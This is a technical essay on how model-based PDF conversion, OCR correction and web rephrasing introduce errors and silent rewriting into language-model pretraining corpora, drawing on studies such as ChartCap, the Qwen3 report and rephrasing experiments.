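This combines a link with a description. Newer olmOCR models don't use anchor text, according to Ai2's toolkit page, so they have to read even a chart's axis numbers from the picture.

The reinforcement learning in version 2 did little to make these descriptions accurate, because none of its tests compares a description with the picture. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), about another converter, notes that olmOCR-Bench has no test of charts either. A model could describe every chart wrongly and still get a high score on that benchmark.

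Olmo 3's PDF text can't contain the alt text that olmOCR 2 was designed to produce, because Ettinger and colleagues used versions of olmOCR older than its first public release in February 2025. Ai2 released olmOCR 2, which was trained on alt text, in October 2025 as version 0.4.0. Olmo 3's PDF text could still contain descriptions that the older model wrote unprompted.

The team's cleanup also removed URL references. If a future corpus combined olmOCR 2 with a similar step, deleting the whole image link would also delete the description, but deleting only the file name would leave a sentence that looks as if the document's author wrote it.

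Some commercial parsers also describe images by default. According to LandingAI's documentation, results from its Agentic Document Extraction service include image descriptions, and customers can change their style by supplying their own prompt. Each description appears in the text field of a chunk marked as a figure, but a pipeline that joins the chunks' text fields would lose that mark. Docling describes figures only if users turn that option on.

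### How often chart descriptions are wrong

The most detailed error rates come from a dataset of chart captions. Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025), in *ChartCap*, captioned 565,000 real charts with a series of models:

1. A small VLM removed diagrams, illustrations and images with more than one chart. This cut the collection from 3.1 million images to 1.2 million.
2. GPT-4o identified each chart's type and title. The team kept nine common types, which left 577,000 charts.
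3. GPT-4o described trends and comparisons, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet read axes and exact values.
4. GPT-4o mini turned the results into sentences.

The team checked 100 random samples from each stage by hand. The third stage was the weakest, at 94% accuracy. Its errors included misreading logarithmic scales, charts with a smaller chart inside them, and scatter plots with no clear pattern.

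They divided the work in the third stage after comparing the two models on 100 charts:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Chart type, title, comparisons, overall trends | 96% | 93% |
| Axes, exact values, highest and lowest points | 68% | 94% |

GPT-4o had trouble locating data points, so it often gave wrong maximum and minimum values. Claude's errors on the broader tasks were mainly in chart types and titles, where it tended to guess the chart's theme. These results suggest that GPT-4o would probably get the eel chart's decline right but would be much less reliable on the figure of "10 tons". A reader might easily trust that figure more because it is so specific.

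Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at reading charts. But a corpus keeps the errors of whatever model converted it, and developers may use it for years.

People checked only the captions for the test set. Comparing a long caption with a chart takes about 145 seconds, so Lim and colleagues had Claude write code to redraw each chart from its caption. A person then compared the redrawn chart with the original, which took about 6 seconds. They reviewed 68,000 captions this way and kept 56,000.

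It would be wrong to conclude that the other 12,000 (18%) all contained errors. A correct caption also fails if it is too vague to redraw the chart from, or if Claude's code is faulty. In a trial on 100 pairs, the method accepted no incorrect captions but rejected 10% of the good ones. If those rates hold for the whole set, the number of good captions was about:

56,000 / 0.9 ≈ 62,000

That is about 91.5% of the 68,000, so 8% or 9% were wrong or too vague. This is roughly consistent with the third stage's 94% accuracy. No one checked the 509,000 training captions individually, but at the same rate about 43,000 of them would be wrong or too vague.

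A converter would probably do worse. ChartCap kept only 18% of the images it started with, and the ones it removed, such as multi-panel figures, are common in scientific papers. Its prompts also split the task into small questions and included instructions not to guess. olmOCR 2 is a much smaller model that has to describe figures while transcribing the rest of the page. But its alt text should be much shorter than ChartCap's captions, which average 231 words, so there is less to get wrong.

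*AI and Accessibility Describing Graphs with Alternative Texts* tested VLMs on a wider range of figures, using 533 images from educational e-books with expert annotations. The models did well on simple pictures such as labeled chemistry diagrams but did much worse on unlabeled charts and complicated 3D figures. The eel chart has no values printed on its bars, so it is probably closer to the hard cases.

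Neither study gives a separate rate for invented causes, but Lim and colleagues suggest where some unsupported claims come from. Authors write captions for readers who have the whole paper, so they often mention things that the picture doesn't show. A model trained on these captions learns to make such claims when it has only the picture. After the team fine-tuned Phi-3.5-vision, a small Microsoft VLM, on 250,000 original captions, it did worse on their test set. Some of that drop is due to style, because long, detailed captions score higher on the test and the original ones are short.

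### Redrawing the chart to score the caption

Lim and colleagues also turned the redrawing method into an automatic metric, the Visual Consistency Score (VCS). A language model converts the caption into code, and a program runs the code to draw a chart. An image encoder then turns both pictures into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The score is the average over *N* charts:

VCS = (1/N) × Σ similarity(original chart, redrawn chart)

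Most caption metrics count how many words or phrases match a reference caption, so they penalize a correct caption that is worded differently. VCS doesn't need a reference, and it agreed with human preferences more often than the standard metrics did.

It is less useful for detecting a single wrong number. If the caption of the eel chart said 15 tons instead of 10, the last bar would be a little taller, but the two pictures would still look almost the same. A companion metric, OCRScore, compares the text printed in the two charts. It would detect a wrong year on the axis but probably not this error, because the eel chart doesn't print the heights of its bars.

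A high score may therefore show mainly that a caption is thorough. On VisText, a set of computer-generated charts with human-written captions, the human captions scored 0.917, while those from Phi-3.5-vision scored 0.944 after training on ChartCap. In one example, the person wrote little more than that the values increased, which is true but not enough to redraw the chart. Human judges also rated the model's captions more accurate in a comparison of 100 samples, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

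### Training on synthetic captions

Even imperfect captions can be good training data. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a captioning model for Tencent's AI team, Hunyuan. They started from Qwen2-VL-7B, the same base model as the first olmOCR, and trained it on GPT-4o captions that people had corrected.

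They then trained the model on pairs of captions, one with hallucinations and one without, to make the accurate one more likely. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), measures progress against a fixed copy of the model, and the gains soon leveled off. Improvement resumed when the team updated the copy and generated new pairs. They also kept the average lengths of the two groups of captions similar so that the model wouldn't just learn to write less. The share of captions without any hallucination rose from 48.3% to 77.9%.

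That share depends on how much a caption says. If each detail has a chance *h* of being wrong and errors are independent, a caption with *n* details is free of errors with probability:

(1 − h)ⁿ

The team evaluated 1,000 captions from each of several datasets, which makes it possible to compare this formula with real results:

| Dataset | Details per caption | Details wrong | Captions with no error | Formula's prediction |
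|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapFusion-120M | 2.6 | 14% | 72% | 68% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 7.0 | 24.9% | 30% | 14% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 8.1 | 4.2% | 78% | 71% |

The actual shares of error-free captions are higher than predicted, probably because errors tend to cluster in the same captions. CapFusion's captions have about three times as many errors per detail as Hunyuan's, but almost as many of them are error-free because they contain so few details. A converter that writes one short line of alt text gets a higher error-free share for the same reason.

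Models trained on the Hunyuan captions scored at least 6.2% better across 15 vision-language tasks than models trained on the same images with their original alt text from the web. This is good evidence that synthetic captions can help, but it applies to training on images and text together. The baseline is also fairly weak, because web alt text is often uninformative or doesn't match the picture.

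Errors could also have a different effect in text-only training. When a model trains on a picture of a brown dog captioned "a black dog", the picture is evidence against the caption. A language model that trains on the text "10 tons in 1920" has no image to compare it with, and the correct figure for a small-town eel fishery is unlikely to appear elsewhere in its training data.

Errors can matter even when the images are present. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) captioned 400,000 images with two VLMs and trained image generators on the captioned images. Differences in caption quality carried over to the generators' output. According to GPT-4o, 17% of the objects named in one model's captions and 20% in the other's weren't in the image. However, the rate for the original captions was 19%, so some of these "hallucinations" may be GPT-4o's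 mistakes, or things a person mentioned without meaning that they were visible.

Yu and colleagues also looked for a way to detect bad words automatically. For each token in a caption, they compared its probability without the image and with it:

p(token | earlier text) − p(token | image, earlier text)

A high value means the image made the word less likely, so the word probably came from the language prior. The values for hallucinated tokens differed slightly from those for other tokens, but the two groups overlapped a lot. A converter could use this difference to flag suspicious descriptions, though it would miss many.

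### Wrong descriptions in text corpora

None of these studies counted wrong figure descriptions in a text pretraining corpus, or compared language models trained on the same documents with and without the descriptions. The closest number is Hugging Face's 0.1% estimate for RolmOCR, but that estimate excludes pages that also have real text.

A trillion tokens of olmOCR output contain 1.3 billion pages. If one in ten of those pages had a chart, and 6% of the chart descriptions contained an error, the corpus would have nearly 8 million wrong descriptions. Both rates are guesses, although 6% matches the error rate of ChartCap's third stage.

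olmOCR 2's output would make a count fairly easy, as long as no one has removed the image links. A search for the link format finds the descriptions, and each file name gives the figure's position on the page. Checking 300 random descriptions against their figures would put an error rate of about 8% within roughly three percentage points. At 145 seconds each, which is what ChartCap's much longer captions took, that is about 12 hours of work.

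## Qwen3: page recognition followed by model refinement

The Olmo 3 team filtered olmOCR's text but didn't have another model reword it. Alibaba's developers added a rewording step for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) explains that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, extracted text from a large number of "PDF-like documents". Qwen2.5, a text-only language model, then refined that text. This produced trillions of tokens for a corpus of about 36 trillion. Even two trillion would be about two and a half times the PDF text in Olmo 3's main pretraining mix.

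The team describes the whole process in three sentences, without giving the prompts, the error checks, the share of tokens that refinement changed or the size of the refining model. Qwen2.5 models range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and a model's size can determine whether it repairs text or damages it. The team's only comment on the outcome is that refining the text "helps improve its quality".

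### Two kinds of model-written text

The Qwen Team lists another source separately. Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions "synthesize" textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code, again amounting to trillions of tokens. If "trillions" means at least two trillion each time, the minimum share of synthetic text depends on the definition:

- **Only the text the team calls synthesized:** 2/36 ≈ 5.6%
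- **All text that a model wrote, including the refined PDFs:** 4/36 ≈ 11.1%

Anyone who estimates Qwen3's synthetic data from the first category alone could therefore miss about half of it.

It is reasonable to separate refined PDFs from synthetic text, as with olmOCR and CraneMath in Olmo 3, because a refined PDF should mostly repeat its author's words. But "refined" could describe changing 1% of the tokens or 20%, which would be 20 billion or 400 billion of the two trillion.

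A breakdown by subject can hide how much of a corpus was extracted or rephrased by models. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists the contents of a 10-trillion-token corpus under headings such as web, books and academic literature. A vision-language model extracted the PDF text, and a small language model rephrased Korean web pages, using prompts for Wikipedia and question-and-answer text, among others. Together these sources supplied trillions of tokens, but neither has its own row in the table. Encyclopedias make up 14.84% of the first training stage, or about a trillion tokens. English Wikipedia has only around five billion words, so most of that category is probably either model-written or the same articles repeated many times.

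### What other developers disclose

The closest open counterpart to Qwen3's process was used to prepare training data for a model with 3 billion parameters. In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe converting scientific books and papers with the first public release of olmOCR. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then removed reference lists, page headers and OCR artifacts, and repaired broken sentences and formulas. Unlike the Qwen Team, they publish their prompts and give a token count for each source.

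The developers of GaMS3, a Slovene model, used their second model for a narrower task. According to *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Google's Gemma 3 first classified each page as content or boilerplate. It was then given the last paragraph of one page and the first paragraph of the next, and joined them. This limits any rewording to the paragraphs around page breaks.

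*Intern-S1* (2025), about a scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a method that uses less compute. MinerU parsed every page, and only pages with equations or special symbols went on to vision-language models, which were 20 times slower.

| Model | What read the pages | What happened to the text next | PDF text in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5 refined it | "Trillions" of tokens |
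| Intern-S1 | MinerU, plus VLMs for difficult pages | Post-processing designed for each converter's typical errors | Part of more than 2.5 trillion scientific tokens |
| Olmo 3 | olmOCR | Filters and rule-based cleanup | 805 billion tokens |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom's own VLM | An unspecified "PDF processing pipeline" | Not listed separately |
| daVinci-LLM | olmOCR | GPT-OSS-120B refined it | 466 billion tokens |
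| GaMS3 | Marker, Llama 4 or Nanonets-OCR-s | Gemma 3 dropped pages and joined page breaks | About 15 billion tokens from its own conversions |

Qin and colleagues also give every data source a processing level from 0 to 9. Refinement by a large model is level 4, where the output must keep the input's meaning but can change its wording. Transcription is only level 1, "format normalization", even when a vision-language model does it. A paper transcribed by olmOCR would therefore get the same level as one copied by a parser if both went through the same later steps.

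Little is public about closed models. Qin and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini in the least transparent of three tiers because outsiders can use them only through an interface, and they blame commercial pressure for the lack of disclosure. Developers who release their models' weights don't necessarily disclose much more. *Institutional Books* (2026), which presents an open pipeline for cleaning the OCR text of books, names Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GLM and Kimi as open-weight models with little public information about their training data. The Qwen Team's three sentences are thus more than many developers offer, and a developer who doesn't mention a refining model may still have used one.

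### Guessing without the page

Like any text-only refiner, Qwen2.5 couldn't check a damaged string against the page and had to guess which word the first model had misread. Bayes' rule describes the ideal guess:

P(word | string, context) ∝ P(string | word) × P(word | context)

The first factor on the right is the chance that the converter would turn this word into this string. The second is the language prior.

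Suppose someone scans a smudged copy of the newsletter, and the converter returns "Survey by Cathrine Warlow" and "come up the rivcr". The second error is easy, because "river" is the only common word that fits. The surname is harder. The page has "Wardlow", but the refiner might also consider "Barlow". Say that Barlow is 20 times as common, that the converter loses the "d" in Wardlow once in 100 times, and that it misreads the "B" in Barlow as "W" once in 500 times. The relative weights are:

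- **Barlow:** 20 × 1/500 = 0.04
- **Wardlow:** 1 × 1/100 = 0.01

The refiner would favor "Barlow" by four to one and credit the survey to the wrong person. This is a sensible guess from the text alone, so a more capable model could make it too. The page itself would show a "W" and probably traces of a "d". Leaving "Warlow" unchanged would also be wrong, but closer to the original.

Real OCR text has both kinds of damage, sometimes in the same sentence. Kanerva and colleagues quote a badly garbled passage from an eighteenth-century book in which someone "went from Cbaud to Cbhh every Suday". The last word must be "Sunday", but the other two could be "Chapel" and "Church", or "Church" both times, and the sentence makes sense either way.

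Qwen2.5 probably received fewer strings like these, since its input came from a vision-language model whose mistakes tend to be real words. If the first model has already changed "Cathrine" to "Catherine", the text contains no visible error for Qwen2.5 to repair. Alibaba also built Qwen2.5-VL on top of Qwen2.5, so both models probably favor many of the same substitutions. The second pass could still fix repeated headers, split words and broken paragraphs, but it is poorly suited to catching silent rewriting and may add more.

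### When correction helps and when it hurts

Suppose a converter gets a fraction *e* of the words wrong. A refiner fixes a fraction *f* of those and spoils a fraction *b* of the correct ones. The new error rate is:

e(1 − f) + (1 − e)b

This is an improvement only if *b* is less than *fe*/(1 − *e*). The limit falls as the first step becomes more accurate. For a refiner that fixes half of all errors, it is 12.5% when a fifth of the words are wrong. olmOCR-2 got only 0.42% of words wrong on the unaltered English pages in FaithC4. At that rate, the same refiner could spoil at most about one correct word in 475.

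Experiments on Swiss newspapers show this pattern. Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, transcribed 94 snippets by hand from a collection spanning 1762 to 2001. They ran five OCR engines on the snippets and had ten language models correct each engine's output. These are the character error rates for four of the models, in percent:

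| OCR engine | Uncorrected | GPT-4o | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 10.88 | 5.09 | 7.63 | 3.41 | 4.13 |
| Tesseract | 9.34 | 7.97 | 9.09 | 6.34 | 6.48 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | 4.63 | 3.65 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 2.23 |
| Apple Vision | 3.66 | 4.11 | 4.80 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Google Document AI | 2.90 | 3.03 | 3.42 | 1.75 | 1.53 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B improved the three noisier outputs but made the two cleanest worse. The other eight models improved all five outputs. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute the damage to smaller models that add text instead of only repairing it.

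The word error rate fell in every case, even where the character error rate rose. When GPT-4o corrected Google's output, the word error rate fell from 12.49% to 8.62%, but the number of character errors per wrong word rose by about 50%. Added text may account for some of this increase. The increase would also occur if the model fixed many one-letter errors and replaced a few other words entirely.

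*A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* reports a much worse result. Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on around 15 pages from each of 14 Spanish works about the Visigoths. Their prompt told the model to keep the content exactly as it was and to change nothing in proper names except accents. The overall character error rate still rose for all five converters they combined with Qwen3. For Marker, the most accurate converter, it rose from 1.3% to 17.2%.

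On clean scans, Marker's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 51.7% after correction. That decline is too large to come mostly from subtle word changes, and it suggests that the model omitted or added long passages in at least one of the three documents in that group. The researchers also saw it return explanations instead of corrected text. In the other four groups, accuracy after correction was only around 90%. Some of the changes there were subtle, such as the correct Latin word "possessores" becoming the Spanish "poseedores".

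This is the nearest published parallel to Qwen3's process, because Marker also uses a model that reads text directly from page images. The parallel is loose, since the Qwen Team may have used a much larger refiner on easier documents. But the GaMS3 developers had a similar experience with Marker's own option for language-model correction, which they skipped because it slowed conversion considerably without significantly improving the results.

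Kanerva and colleagues tested six open-weight models as well as GPT-4o. On the English books, the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, removed 39% of the character errors, while Mixtral increased them by 15%. On the Finnish newspapers, all six made the text worse, by 19% to 77%. None of the six models' developers listed Finnish as a supported language.

Those scores also depend on a program that trimmed anything the models wrote before or after the corrected text. Llama models routinely added an introduction and a list of their changes. Without trimming, Llama 3.1 70B's 39% improvement would have been a 54% deterioration. A corpus builder who skipped this step would be adding the model's remarks to text counted as human.

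### What a careful system can do

The best evidence for text-only correction comes from a competition. In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) gave four teams OCR text to correct from newspapers and books in English, French and German. Their error measure is like the character error rate, but its denominator also includes inserted characters. The winning system, from the National Library of France and Mistral AI, reduced the error from 2.26% to 0.50%.

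The winners trained a 24-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens of the library's pre-1900 documents, then on examples of OCR text paired with corrections. When the system ran, a judging step checked for invented text, omissions and overcorrection, and sent suspicious results back for up to three more attempts. That reduced the share of flagged results from 42% to 6%. If a correction changed more than 15% of a document's characters, a larger model handled the document instead.

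The competition also scored how consistently each system helped, by subtracting the share of passages it made worse from the share it improved. The winner scored 0.90, so it made at most 5% of passages worse. A system that prompted Qwen3 8B without extra training scored 0.595 on the French texts, yet its total error rate there rose from 1.76% to 1.85%. It improved most passages but must have damaged a few badly. Its safeguard accepted any output 0.35 to 2.8 times as long as the input, so it would have accepted a correction that lost half the passage.

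The winner cut errors from 5.46% to 0.82% on the noisiest German books. There was little to gain on the cleanest books, where the best result was a drop from 0.40% to 0.29%.

Ehrmann and colleagues designed the scoring for people searching an archive. It ignores capitalization and punctuation, and the reference texts don't preserve old letterforms such as the long s. The researchers caution that the gains show the text is easier to search, not that it is a fully faithful copy.

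Reference texts that a model has corrected are a bigger problem. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) used OpenAI's o1 to correct both the pages that models would read and the Latin passages that served as the right answers, to keep OCR noise from distorting the comparison. That is reasonable for a test of finding Latin, but if o1 replaced a rare form with a common one in both places, the altered form would count as correct.

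The effect of Qwen3's second step is therefore uncertain. A strong refiner with checks like the winner's could have improved the text, while a small one with only a prompt could have made it less accurate. The cost of processing trillions of tokens favors a small model. Refinement might be worthwhile for training in either case, since Qin and colleagues conclude from their experiments that deeper processing of the data makes models more capable. But that finding is about the trained model's abilities, not the accuracy of the text.

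### Keeping the text from before the correction

One way for builders of open corpora to limit unwanted rewriting is to mark probable errors without changing the text. OCRerrcr, the error-flagging model in *Common Corpus*, was trained on about 1,000 documents with hand-labeled errors and can estimate a document's error rate without a correct copy. It does this better than a faster tool that scores whole documents, but it takes a lot of compute on very large corpora because it processes every token. A builder could use it to send only the flagged passages to a correcting model, leaving the rest unchanged.

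Another approach is to go back to the scans. Slovenia's national library gave the GaMS3 team PDFs, some of which came with older OCR text full of errors. The team discarded that text and converted the pages again with newer models. This takes more resources than correcting the old text, but the new converter works from the page itself.

A builder who uses a text-only refiner can keep both the raw and the corrected text. Konstantinidis and colleagues compare searches over the two, and store page numbers and coordinates that locate each segment on the scan. The competition's files also keep the original OCR text separate from each system's correction. Qin and colleagues describe releasing their refined datasets, prompts and code. If the release also included the olmOCR text from before refinement, other researchers could see exactly what GPT-OSS-120B changed.

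The same comparison would supply the most important number missing from the Qwen3 report. If the Qwen Team still has the text that Qwen2.5-VL produced, a program could align a sample of it with the refined version and count the tokens that differ. The team would need the page images only to find out which changes were correct.

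## Rephrased web corpora: what openly rewritten text does to a model

The Qwen Team presumably wanted its refined PDFs to keep most of the original wording. Developers who rephrase web pages deliberately ask for new wording and label the result as synthetic, so they can compare models trained with and without it. That comparison is much harder with silent rewriting, because nobody knows which words changed. The many experiments on declared rewriting are therefore the closest evidence of how silent rewriting affects a model. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) write in *NeMo Data Designer* that rephrased and augmented web text commonly supplies tens of billions to trillions of pretraining tokens.

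### How rephrasing works

A program takes a web page, adds a prompt that fixes the style, and sends both to a fairly small language model, the generator. The output goes into the corpus, usually mixed with unaltered web text. A common prompt asks for prose in the style of Wikipedia. For the chronicle sentence in the newsletter, it might produce:

> According to an old chronicle, eels were once so plentiful in the river that local people never went hungry.

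The rewrite drops the old spelling and a little of the meaning, since the chronicle's claim is only that nobody *needed* to go hungry. Another common prompt turns the page into questions and answers.

Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced the method in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) and found that it improved models of about 1.3 billion parameters. NVIDIA then used several prompts to rephrase about two trillion tokens for its corpus Nemotron-CC. This history comes from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Hugging Face's rephrased corpus FinePhrase.

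### A thousand small models

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of the method in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training more than 1,000 language models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens each. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. Mistral-7B, an open model, wrote three kinds of synthetic text: Wikipedia-style rephrasings, question-and-answer rephrasings, and textbooks. For a textbook, Mistral-7B drew up a ten-chapter outline from a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

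The researchers scored the models by their loss on held-out human text, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better. They fitted a curve to the loss of a one-billion-parameter model as the number of training tokens D grew:

loss(D) = B / D^β + E

B, β and E are fitted numbers, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4%.

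| Training text | Compared with Common Crawl alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| 1/3 rephrased, 2/3 natural | Same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens, at larger budgets |
| 2/3 rephrased, 1/3 natural | Similar to the 1/3 mixture, but slightly worse than it for larger models |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| 1/3 textbooks, 2/3 natural | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
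| 2/3 textbooks, 1/3 natural | Worse |

If natural text took 500 billion tokens to reach a given loss, a mixture with one-third rephrased text would take 50 to 100 billion. The gain would be somewhat smaller over a well-filtered corpus, because unfiltered Common Crawl is full of menus, advertisements and broken sentences, which a rewrite removes. Kang and colleagues also extend their curves to 8 trillion tokens and to models of 400 billion parameters, far beyond anything they trained, so results at that scale are forecasts.

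They recommend about 30% rephrased text, though between 20% and 50% is a safer reading of the evidence. Their main experiments included 33%, but their finer search tested nothing between 20% and 50%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

The same generator produced the textbooks and the rephrasings, so the difference between them must come from how it used the source. A model rephrasing a page works from the full text, while a model writing a chapter from an outline has to fill in nearly everything from its own training. Kang and colleagues found that, after a single round of training, only the textbook mixtures showed the pattern that theories of model collapse predict.

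### Which rewriting helps most

Niklaus and colleagues varied the prompt, the model that rephrased the text, and the source pages one at a time. In the standard setup, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Google's Gemma 3 1B did the rephrasing. The original text was FineWeb-HQ, web pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value.

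| Training text | What the generator writes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Math | A word problem and its solution | 15.3 |
| Table | A table, a question and an answer | 14.8 |
| Diverse QA pairs | Up to eight questions and answers | 14.6 |
| FAQ | A list of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Tutorial | Step-by-step instructions | 14.3 |
| DCLM | (nothing; a strong filtered web corpus) | 13.8 |
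| Continue | A continuation of the page | 13.7 |
| Guided rewrite | An improved version, after planning | 13.7 |
| Distill | A condensed version | 13.2 |
| Wikipedia | A paraphrase in formal English | 13.1 |
| Knowledge list | A list of facts | 13.1 |
| Summarize | A summary | 13.0 |
| Extract knowledge | Textbook-like passages of facts | 11.8 |
| FineWeb-HQ | (nothing) | 11.8 |

The paper counts a prompt as successful if it beats DCLM, and most don't. But the generator rewrote text from FineWeb-HQ, so FineWeb-HQ is the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of rewriting. The Wikipedia paraphrase beat FineWeb-HQ by 1.3 points, and the math prompt beat it by 3.5. Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between runs with different random seeds, so small differences in the table mean little.

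Much of the gain from structured formats may come from practice with the format of the tests. A model trained on tables written by SmolLM2, Hugging Face's small model, beat DCLM by 18.7 points on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a passage. That test accounts for about 1.5 points of the average. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, the same model scored 7.7 against DCLM's 9.3. Niklaus and colleagues caution against confusing better data with a better match to the benchmarks.

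Larger generators did little to improve scores. With the math prompt, text from Gemma 3 generators led to scores of 13.8 at 270 million parameters, 15.3 at 1 billion, 15.1 at 4 billion, 14.7 at 12 billion and 14.8 at 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3. Their 8-billion-parameter generator beat the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion one did no better than the 8-billion one and was consistently worse for Wikipedia-style text.

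The model family mattered more. Averaged over the four new formats (math, table, FAQ and tutorial), text from SmolLM2 scored 16.6, against 15.5 for Falcon 3 and 14.5 for Qwen 3. Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's lead largely to its more varied output. In 10,000 math outputs, SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings (counted by the first ten characters), while Qwen 3 used only 40. The other families fit this explanation poorly. Falcon 3 came second with only 476 openings, and Gemma 3 had 1,857 but scored just 0.2 points above Qwen 3. SmolLM2's earlier training on rewriting tasks, which the paper also mentions, is at least as plausible a cause.

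The quality of the pages made a large difference, both for the pages the generator rewrote and for the originals mixed in. These are the results with the tutorial prompt:

| Pages rewritten | Original pages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low quality | 8.8 |
| Low quality | Low quality | 9.6 |
| None | High quality | 11.8 |
| Low quality | High quality | 13.0 |
| High quality | Low quality | 13.6 |
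| High quality | High quality | 14.3 |

Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten bad ones raised the model's score from 11.8 to 13.0. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that source quality has minimal impact when the originals are good, but that is too strong. The score varied by 1.8 points across the four sources they tried, more than any prompt's lead over DCLM in the main comparison.

Leaving out the originals lowered the score for all four new formats, by 0.1 points for math and 2.0 for tutorials. The best share of rephrased text was 60% to 80%, about twice what Kang and colleagues recommend. The two studies measure different things, though. Training on human prose lowers loss on human prose, while training on questions and answers raises scores on many of the benchmarks.

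SmolLM2 produced the finished corpus of 486 billion tokens by rewriting FineWeb pages in the four new formats. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost roughly $40,000 at the rental price Ai2 used for olmOCR. The table version scored 17.2, which is 3.4 points above DCLM.

### What rewriting does to the facts

Kang and colleagues print a sample that shows how a rewrite can go wrong. The source is an advertisement for a Porsche intercooler with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The Wikipedia-style version keeps the figures but adds that the part is "an ideal choice" for Porsche owners who want more performance. In the question-and-answer version, one question is about the cooling area of the stock unit, and the answer is that it is 100% more than that of the stock unit. Another question is where to install the bolts, because the verb in "Bolts in stock location"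 was misread as a noun.

The best counts of such errors come from hospital notes. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrase 4.6 million notes. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 to split a small sample of originals and rewrites into more than 10,000 single claims and check them against each other. Precision is the share of the rewrite's claims that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's claims that the rewrite preserves.

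| Generator and notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole sample | 90% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, notes over 2,000 words | 90% | 31% |
| The same long notes, in pieces of about 150 words | 87% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, whole sample | 97% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B, notes over 2,000 words | 96% | 72% |
| The same long notes, in pieces of about 150 words | 94% | 78% |

Omission was thus a much bigger problem than invention. Splitting the long notes saved many facts but produced more unsupported claims, because the model sometimes guessed at context that was in another piece. The most common mistake was misreading the clinical situation. The generators also confused blood pressure with breathing rate, and made up names and dates where the hospital had blanked them out. On the Uruguayan archive pages, VLMs similarly wrote plausible words for text they couldn't read.

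Rewriting mainly lost detail. Classifiers trained and tested on rewritten notes predicted deaths and readmissions about as well as those using the originals, but their accuracy score fell by 4% to 10% when they had to choose among some 8,000 diagnosis codes.

Rewriting is especially likely to drop names. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewritten articles kept only about 52% of the people, places and organizations named in the originals, and their average length fell from 231 words to 139. The researchers read ten of the rewrites and judged that nine preserved the key facts well enough for their purpose. Someone skimming for the gist may not notice that half the names are gone. Rewriting doesn't always shorten a text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), 64% of 91,953 abstracts rewritten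 by 23 model versions were longer than the originals.

These losses depend heavily on the generator's training. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a one-billion-parameter model for good prose and for keeping the source's meaning, structure and approximate length. Across 30,000 documents, its rewrites preserved 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than rewrites by models that were only prompted. If RePro omitted 4% of the points, the worst of those models would have omitted about half.

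Without such training, small generators can be very unreliable. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used an ordinary one-billion-parameter model to turn 1,000 web documents into questions and answers. A judging model found 57% of the results wrong or unsupported and another 8% off topic. After they trained the generator with a reward for faithfulness, 96% of its results were judged faithful. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the same kind of judging model had supplied the reward. A separate check on names showed less improvement, with the share of outputs in which more than 80% of the names matched the source rising from 62% to 76%.

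Writing new documents, rather than restating existing ones, can introduce factual errors. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model learned to write documents related to a given one, and a judging model found factual errors in 15% of them in a smaller experiment and 9% in a larger one. About a third of the documents made no factual claims, and among the rest the error rates were 23% and 13%.

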